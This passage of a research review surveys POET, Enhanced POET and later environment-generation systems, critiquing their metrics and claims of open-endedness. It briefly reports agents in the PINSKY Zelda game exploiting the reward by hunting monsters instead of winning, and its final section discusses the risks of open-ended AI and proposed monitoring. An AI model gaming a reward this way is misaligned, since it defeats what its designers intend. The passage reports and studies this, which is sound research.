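The first condition excludes courses that old agents already handle comfortably, and the second excludes impossible courses, which a program could otherwise produce in any quantity.

Wang and colleagues compared five runs of the original POET on its old terrain with five runs of Enhanced POET on CPPN terrain. At first the counts rose at a similar rate. The original's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's kept rising until the runs ended at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. The 2019 experiments had lasted 25,200 iterations at most, so they could hardly have revealed the plateau.

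An Enhanced POET run keeps 40 courses active and takes about 12 days on 750 processor cores. That is 9,000 core-days, about three and a half times as much as one of the main 2019 runs.

In the comparison, Enhanced POET kept producing new, solvable courses for longer than the original POET, but both the algorithm and the terrain had changed. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the original's plateau to its limited obstacles. They could have tested this by running the new algorithm on the old terrain and plotting its ANNECS count. They did test PATA-EC and the new transfer rule separately on the old terrain, but reported the difficulty and variety of the courses rather than ANNECS.

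### What the count leaves out

Other researchers adopted ANNECS. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), for example, builds on Enhanced POET by letting the agents' networks grow. It treats a rising ANNECS count as a sign that the algorithm keeps producing novel and interesting environments.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, dispute that reading. They imagine a learning process that comes to generate only mazes. The agent struggles with each new maze before solving it, so each one adds to the ANNECS count. The count could rise forever while the agent learned nothing that would help it outside a maze.

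This objection applies to Enhanced POET because ANNECS measures novelty by what the run's own agents can do. If those agents are narrow, a slight variation on an old course may defeat them all and count as new. An agent that could cross almost anything would find new courses too easy, so the count would stop rising. A rising count can therefore mean that the courses are getting more varied or that the agents generalise badly.

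A matrix of scores from one run shows that the agents were narrow. Wang and colleagues tested the agents paired with the first 80 courses on all 80. Every agent solved its own course. Most failed on courses created much later, which were usually harder, but they also had limited success on earlier ones. No agent could solve most of the courses.

Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the courses pose very different challenges. They may be right, but each agent trained on one fixed course and may have fitted its gait to those particular bumps. Testing the agents on slightly altered versions of their own courses would help distinguish the two explanations.

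Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, tried to fix ANNECS by adding a third condition, that a language model must judge a new task interesting compared with those already solved. In five runs of their system, which also uses a language model to invent the tasks, the revised count rose for as long as their resources allowed.

The third condition excludes trivial variations only as reliably as the language model recognises them. Faldor and colleagues' algorithm also uses a language model to discard uninteresting tasks, so the revised count includes, in the algorithm's favour, something it already selects for. Their test of success is also imperfect. It relies on code written by a language model, and in a study with 50 participants, people's judgments matched its results 72.7% of the time.

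Another approach is to test a run's agents on tasks from outside the run. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, evolve reward functions instead of terrain and score every agent under every reward, much as PATA-EC scores every agent on every course. Before evolution began, they also chose ten tasks in a card game. Afterwards they froze the evolved agents and trained a controller to switch among them. With 10,000 practice episodes, the controller did better than agents trained from scratch on each task for 20,000. This shows that the evolved skills were useful for tasks the run had not generated, but it doesn't measure general ability, because the tasks all came from the same card game. Wang and colleagues report no such test for Enhanced POET.

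### The family tree

Wang and colleagues also point to a family tree of the first 100 courses in one run, which links each course to the one it was copied from. The tree has several deep branches that split into smaller ones, as in the tree of life. In most earlier simulations of evolution, one successful type replaced all the others, leaving a single long trunk with a few twigs at the end. The family tree also shows that most successful transfers were between closely related courses, though some agents moved to distant branches.

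*TerraLingua* (2026) describes simulated societies of language-model agents that leave written artifacts for one another. Some conditions produced more novel artifacts than others, but those artifacts were simpler, and later ones didn't build on them. *TerraLingua* concludes that novelty counts as open-ended development only alongside persistence, long lines of descent and rising complexity. Enhanced POET's tree provides evidence of descent, which a count of new courses can't.

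Still, 100 courses is a small sample, enough to fill a population of 40 only two and a half times, which leaves little time for one branch to crowd out the rest. POET also encourages branching by favoring novel courses and removing the oldest ones instead of making courses compete to survive. A tree from the end of a 60,000-iteration run would better test whether the branches last.

### How far "unbounded" holds

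No finite experiment can show that a process never ends. The ANNECS curve shows that Enhanced POET hadn't run out of new courses after 60,000 iterations, but the slight slowdown after 30,000 has at least two possible explanations. The supply of new courses may have been shrinking, or the courses may have been getting harder and taking longer to learn. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation but don't show the data behind it.

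Even if they are right, a count that rises without limit can slow until it has practically stopped. If each new course took 1% longer to solve than the one before, the thousandth would take about 20,000 times as long as the first. PATA-EC also needs more and more computation, because POET has to test an ever larger archive of agents on each candidate course.

Wang and colleagues think it inevitable that Enhanced POET will eventually run out of new courses that the walker can physically cross, and that ANNECS will then flatten. They attribute this limit to the domain and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". On this view, Enhanced POET would keep inventing environments in a rich enough domain.

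That is a much weaker claim than the title suggests, and it is hard to test without such a world. Besides the domain, the walkers' networks may also be a limit, because their fixed size restricts how much each walker can learn, however varied the ground becomes. Anne and colleagues similarly suggest that the shortage of strategies in their games may come from the games themselves or from the small networks that play them.

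Whether a richer world would be enough also depends on what counts as open-ended. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses a definition from Hughes and colleagues, which requires a system to keep producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. Things are novel if they become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that a system could meet this definition without its agents getting better at anything.

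They propose to measure how much an agent must know about its environment to reach a given level of reward. They work with bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. If *θ* stands for the unknown facts about the environment and *A* for the chosen action, the information needed for an average reward of at least *ρ* is

$$
B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)
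$$

Here *r̄* is the average reward for an action, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action depends on the facts. The formula gives the least information needed to earn the reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep improving so that this amount, averaged over time, grows in proportion to the time spent.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that an endless supply of options doesn't guarantee this. If there are infinitely many actions whose average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the averaged amount can grow no faster than the logarithm of time. Their example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has a fixed value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. Only about 16% are worth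 turning on, so the agent can always do better, but only by finding them.

They don't analyse POET, and an obstacle course is not a bandit problem. But their result is a reason not to infer endless learning from the infinite number of landscapes that CPPNs can generate. Endless learning depends on whether new landscapes keep requiring knowledge that improves performance.

*A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, sets a different requirement for strong open-endedness, which is that the system must change the rules that determine what it can reach. A system with fixed rules may follow endlessly many paths, but they all lie within the space of possibilities those rules define in advance. Enhanced POET comes closer to meeting this requirement than the original did, because the networks that generate its terrain can grow. But the walker's body, the physics, the reward and the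 task of reaching the far end of the terrain stay the same throughout a run.

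## Environment generation after POET

Later researchers varied what Enhanced POET had kept fixed, including the walker's body, its reward and its task. Some adapted POET's algorithm to new settings, and others borrowed a single idea, such as mutating environments. Many more cite POET only as a forerunner.

### A video game and evolving bodies

POET's walker earns reward for any forward progress, whereas many games reward the player only for winning. In *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) studied PINSKY, which adapts POET to a two-dimensional game based on Zelda. The player has to pick up a key and carry it to a door while being chased by monsters. Mutation adds, removes or moves walls, monsters and keys, and in some runs it can also add doors.

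These mutations can make a level impossible, for instance by walling off the key, and the agent's score is a poor guide to difficulty. PINSKY therefore replaces POET's score limits with two test players. It rejects a level as too easy if a player making random moves can win, and as too hard if a planning program can't. The planner has 40 milliseconds per move and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves. This check works only for games that a program can simulate quickly, and it may reject some levels that are possible.

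The game's own reward caused another problem. It gave one point each for killing a monster, picking up the key and opening a door, so an agent could earn more by hunting monsters than by winning. Dharna and colleagues replaced it with

$$
R =
\begin{cases}
1 - n/N, & \text{if the agent reaches the goal} \\
-1 + n/N, & \text{if it dies}
\end{cases}
$$

where *n* is the number of steps taken and *N* the maximum allowed. In levels with one door, PINSKY's agents solved 90% and 83% of levels in two runs with the new reward, compared with 62% in one run with the old. With several doors, they solved 29% in one run with the new reward, and 13% and 8% in two runs with the old.

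To study transfer, Dharna and colleagues grouped the levels by their numbers of doors, monsters, walls and keys and by the distances the player had to cover. Most transfers stayed within a group; in one run with several doors, 66% did. But in the six runs that used the test players, between 39% and 75% of solved levels had received an agent from another group. Dharna and colleagues conclude that transfer between groups is rare but crucial.

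The evidence that transfers between groups were "crucial" is weaker than it looks. The paper also describes the same percentages as the probability that a level was solved given a transfer from another group, which is a different quantity. On either reading, some of the levels might have been solved without those transfers. Blocking only the transfers between groups would test the claim directly, but the paper doesn't report such an experiment.

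Removing the two test players made the levels much less varied. The share of solved levels also fell, to 61% with one door and 10% with several, although some of the unsolved levels may have been impossible.

In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) kept POET's obstacle courses but let the walker's body evolve too. Evolving the body and controller together is difficult because the controller adapts to the current body. Most later changes to the body then lower the score, so the body soon stops changing.

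Eight numbers set the lengths and widths of the walker's leg segments. Stensby and colleagues replaced ES with a genetic algorithm that used 192 walkers per course. They compared POET with training on flat ground alone and with a hand-made curriculum. The curriculum rotated through flat ground, pits, rough ground, stumps and stairs every five generations, changing to the next course each time, and made an obstacle course harder once a walker scored 150 on it. Each method got ten runs of 384,000 trial walks.

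POET produced the most varied bodies, even among the walkers on a single flat course. Stensby and colleagues suspect that transfer helped, since a varied population is more likely to include a body that suits another course. They didn't test this explanation.

Walkers trained on the hand-made curriculum generalised more broadly. They did best on the hardest of 50 unfamiliar courses, while POET's walkers did best on their own courses and slight variations of them. But POET's courses were still fairly easy when the runs ended, so its walkers had less chance to prepare for difficult ground.

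### Training one generalist

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "unsupervised environment design" in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses them to suit the agent's progress. The aim is usually to train a single generalist agent rather than a population of specialists like POET's.

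Random choices rarely produce a structured maze. A generator that simply tries to minimise the agent's score has a different problem, because it can seal off the goal. The solution proposed by Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED, trains three networks: a teacher that designs mazes, a learner, and a rival that attempts the same mazes. Both agents make several attempts at each maze, and PAIRED estimates the learner's regret as

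$$
\text{regret} \approx \max(\text{rival's scores}) - \text{mean}(\text{learner's scores})
$$

The teacher and the rival are rewarded for high regret, which is the rival's best score minus the learner's average score, and the learner is rewarded for reducing it. If the rival's best score is 0.9 and the learner averages 0.2, the teacher's reward is 0.7. If the goal is unreachable, both agents score zero, so the teacher's reward is also zero. Once the learner masters simple mazes, the teacher has to find harder ones that the rival can still solve.

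Dennis and colleagues also prove that if the scores for success and failure are far enough apart, minimising the largest regret selects an agent that succeeds in every solvable maze, provided such an agent exists. For example, success might always score between 0.8 and 1, and failure between 0 and 0.1. An agent that succeeds in every solvable maze then never has a regret above 0.2, while an agent that fails in even one has a regret of at least 0.7 there. Maximising the lowest score offers no such guarantee, because a single impossible maze can give every agent the same lowest score.

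The proof assumes exact regret, but PAIRED only estimates regret, and the estimate is too low when the rival also fails on a solvable maze. PAIRED also needed improvements to compete with later methods. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) tests several, including bonuses that encourage the teacher and both agents to vary their choices. With such changes, PAIRED performed comparably to methods such as ACCEL.

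Dennis and colleagues criticise POET for its hand-set score limits and for the computation it spends testing every agent in many new environments. Both criticisms are fair, but Dennis and colleagues also wrongly describe POET as a population of "minimax" adversaries, generators that try to make the agent's score as low as possible. POET's minimal criterion rejects courses on which the agent scores too low, and Dharna and colleagues draw the same distinction. PAIRED's better results than population-based minimax training therefore don't show that it beats POET.

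### Language models as inventors

*LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) replaced Enhanced POET's terrain-drawing network with a language model, because the environments in earlier versions tended to stop getting harder. The experiments used Evolution Gym, where simulated soft robots move through worlds made of small blocks.

LLM-POET generates environments with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on hand-made environments paired with captions. Given a description such as "environment with many holes", the model produces a grid of characters, each standing for a type of block or an empty space. To mutate an environment, LLM-POET either runs the same description again, which gives a different result, or first has a language model rewrite the description. Each has a 50% chance.

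Aki and colleagues compared each agent's score with the best score from five attempts to train a new agent on the same environment with PPO alone. The average advantage was 1.11 ± 0.42 for LLM-POET and 0.83 ± 0.42 for Enhanced POET. LLM-POET's advantage was 34% larger, but the difference of 0.28 is smaller than either margin of uncertainty, which Aki and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling the uncertainty high. The advantage is also a poor measure of variety, since a set of very similar environments could all be hard to learn from scratch.

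OMNI-EPIC (Faldor et al., 2025) removes POET's restriction to a single task by writing both the environment and its reward as code. For example, it could use the same ball and moving target for two tasks, one that rewards hitting the target and one that penalises touching it.

The system creates and learns a task in five steps:

1. It picks a task from its archive and retrieves similar ones, including tasks that agents failed to learn.
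2. A language model uses these examples to propose a new task in words.
3. A language model turns the proposal into Python code. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix it.
4. A language model compares the result with the most similar archived tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
5. An agent trains on the task, and an automatic test decides whether it succeeded. The task then enters the archive as a success, or as a failure if revised versions don't help.

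The fourth step matters because code can describe endless learnable but pointless tasks, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. In principle, Python can describe any environment a computer can simulate, but Faldor and colleagues' experiments used one physics simulator and mainly one robot, which could move forwards or backwards, turn, jump or do nothing. As in Enhanced POET, they trained a separate specialist for each task.

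### Systems from 2026

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write both the environments and the policies, which are the programs that act in them. The main experiments use GPT-5.2 for both. The two sides play a zero-sum game, in which a policy's success is the environment designer's loss.

In each round, the model writes several variations of the latest policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment. It then tests every stored policy in every stored environment and calculates how often to use each policy:

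$$
p^* = \arg\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i m_{ij}
$$

Here *m*ᵢⱼ is policy *i*'s success rate in environment *j*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of using that policy. The formula gives the mixture with the highest success rate in its worst environment. Finally, the model writes several variations of the latest environment, and COvolve keeps the one on which this mixture does worst.

Suppose an old policy always succeeds in environment 1 and never in environment 2, while a new one succeeds half the time in environment 1 and always in environment 2. Using the new policy alone guarantees a success rate of only 50%. Using the old policy a third of the time and the new one otherwise gives a success rate of 67% in both environments.

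Sygkounas and colleagues tested COvolve on mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. In an unfamiliar town, the mixture completed 71% of drives, compared with 62% for the latest policy alone and 13% for an equal mixture of all policies. These are averages over only two runs. In three standard mazes, the mixture and the latest policy both succeeded every time, so those tests show no benefit from the mixture.

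GPT-5.2 failed to write a policy for the hardest environments without going through the earlier ones first. As in the POET experiments, the hardest environments came from the system's own curriculum, which biases the comparison.

Sygkounas and colleagues criticise POET for training separate policies, which they say leads to forgetting. But their own method, COvolve, also keeps policies written for particular environments. Its main addition to POET is a rule for choosing among these policies when the next environment is unknown.

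In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite POET as a precedent but question inventing environments around the agent being trained. Their agents are language models that complete tasks through a computer's command line. Each environment contains files, an instruction and an automatic test of the result.

They measure a task's difficulty by how unusual its steps are:

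$$
D = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \left[-\log p(\text{scenario}_t) - \log p(\text{skill}_t \mid \text{scenario}_t)\right]
$$

The probabilities come from general knowledge of such tasks, not from the agent's own results. A task gets harder if it has more steps (*L*) or involves rarer situations or skills. A group of language-model agents makes one of these changes at a time and keeps the new version only if a reference solution passes the test, taking no action fails it, and the environment meets a list of quality rules.

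The system builds a line of 15 generations from each of 500 starting environments. The trained agent has no part in creating these environments, but it moves to the next one only after solving the current one in at least seven of eight attempts.

Fan and colleagues compared this method with co-evolution, which created new environments from the agent's failures every 50 training steps, and with merging several difficult environments into one. Claude Opus 5 built the environments for all three methods. The best scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line skills, were:

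| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment evolution | 71.5% | 64.9% |
| Co-evolution | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Merged environments | 60.0% | 52.8% |

These scores are the highest from evaluations run every ten steps on the test itself, so all of them are probably somewhat too high. The gaps are still large, which suggests that a generator can be good without feedback on the learner's failures, at least when it is a strong model that can check its own tasks, which POET did not have. Fan and colleagues plan to test whether the method still works when the same model both builds the environments and learns from them.

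*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) also cites POET. Its coding agent builds three-dimensional worlds and raises the difficulty through eight levels based on path length and the number of obstacles. The learner is a language model that writes rules for itself after failures. It reached 90% success on an outside navigation test, compared with 72% after training at a fixed difficulty and 50% without training. In this experiment, the learner's progress determined when the difficulty rose, but people had defined the levels beforehand.

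### What later systems kept

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey, place POET among systems in which agents and environments shape each other's development. They list it with PAIRED, LLM-POET, OMNI-EPIC and COvolve under the construction of executable worlds. These systems share a purpose, but they keep different parts of POET:

| System | New environments | Control of difficulty | Agents | Transfer between environments |
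|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINSKY | Random mutation | Random player and planner | Population of specialists | Yes |
| POET with evolving bodies | Random mutation | POET's score limits | A population for each course | Yes, without fine-tuning first |
| LLM-POET | Language-model mutation | New environments come from high-scoring ones | Population of specialists | Yes |
| PAIRED | Trained teacher | Estimated regret | One learner and a rival | No |
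| OMNI-EPIC | Code based on archived tasks | Language model's judgement and past results | Archive of specialists | New tasks build on earlier training |
| COvolve | Language-model mutation of code | Lowest success rate among candidates | Mixture of stored policies | No |
| Environment evolution | Language-model mutation | Solvability checks and pass rate | One | No |

Newer systems have kept POET's practice of changing existing environments more often than its transfer of agents between them, which appears mainly in direct adaptations of POET. One likely reason is that a single large model can learn many skills, while training a population of such models would be very expensive. Most of the newer systems also control difficulty in some way, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats adapting difficulty to the agent as one of three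 main ways to develop environments.

### The larger ambition and its risks

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn by itself how to produce general AI. The proposal has three parts: learning the design of neural networks, learning the learning algorithms, and generating effective environments. POET addresses only the third. Clune argues that AI-generating algorithms may be the fastest path to general AI, but says that building AI by hand could get there first. Faldor and colleagues present OMNI-EPIC as progress towards such an algorithm.

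An algorithm that invents its own problems is also harder to steer. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can control such a system predictably without losing the creativity that makes it useful. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* argues that rules which work early on may stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep updating them. It also argues that a system without a fixed objective may develop values nobody specified.

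The concern about changing objectives hardly applies to POET, whose reward is fixed, but it applies more to OMNI-EPIC, where a language model writes a new reward for every task. Even a single fixed reward can go wrong, as PINSKY's monster-hunting agents showed. Dharna and colleagues could find and correct that mistake by hand, which would be much harder with thousands of machine-written rewards.

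Some of the 2026 systems already restrict environment generation to gain more control over it. COvolve's environment designer must use human-written functions that keep its environments solvable. Fan and colleagues had people review environments during development and turned each missed defect into a new rule for the automatic checks. These measures mainly protect training quality and don't address what a more capable agent might learn to do. For that, Zong and colleagues recommend isolated test systems, continuous monitoring, the ability to return to an earlier version, and points at which people can intervene, but they acknowledge that they haven't developed these into concrete safeguards.
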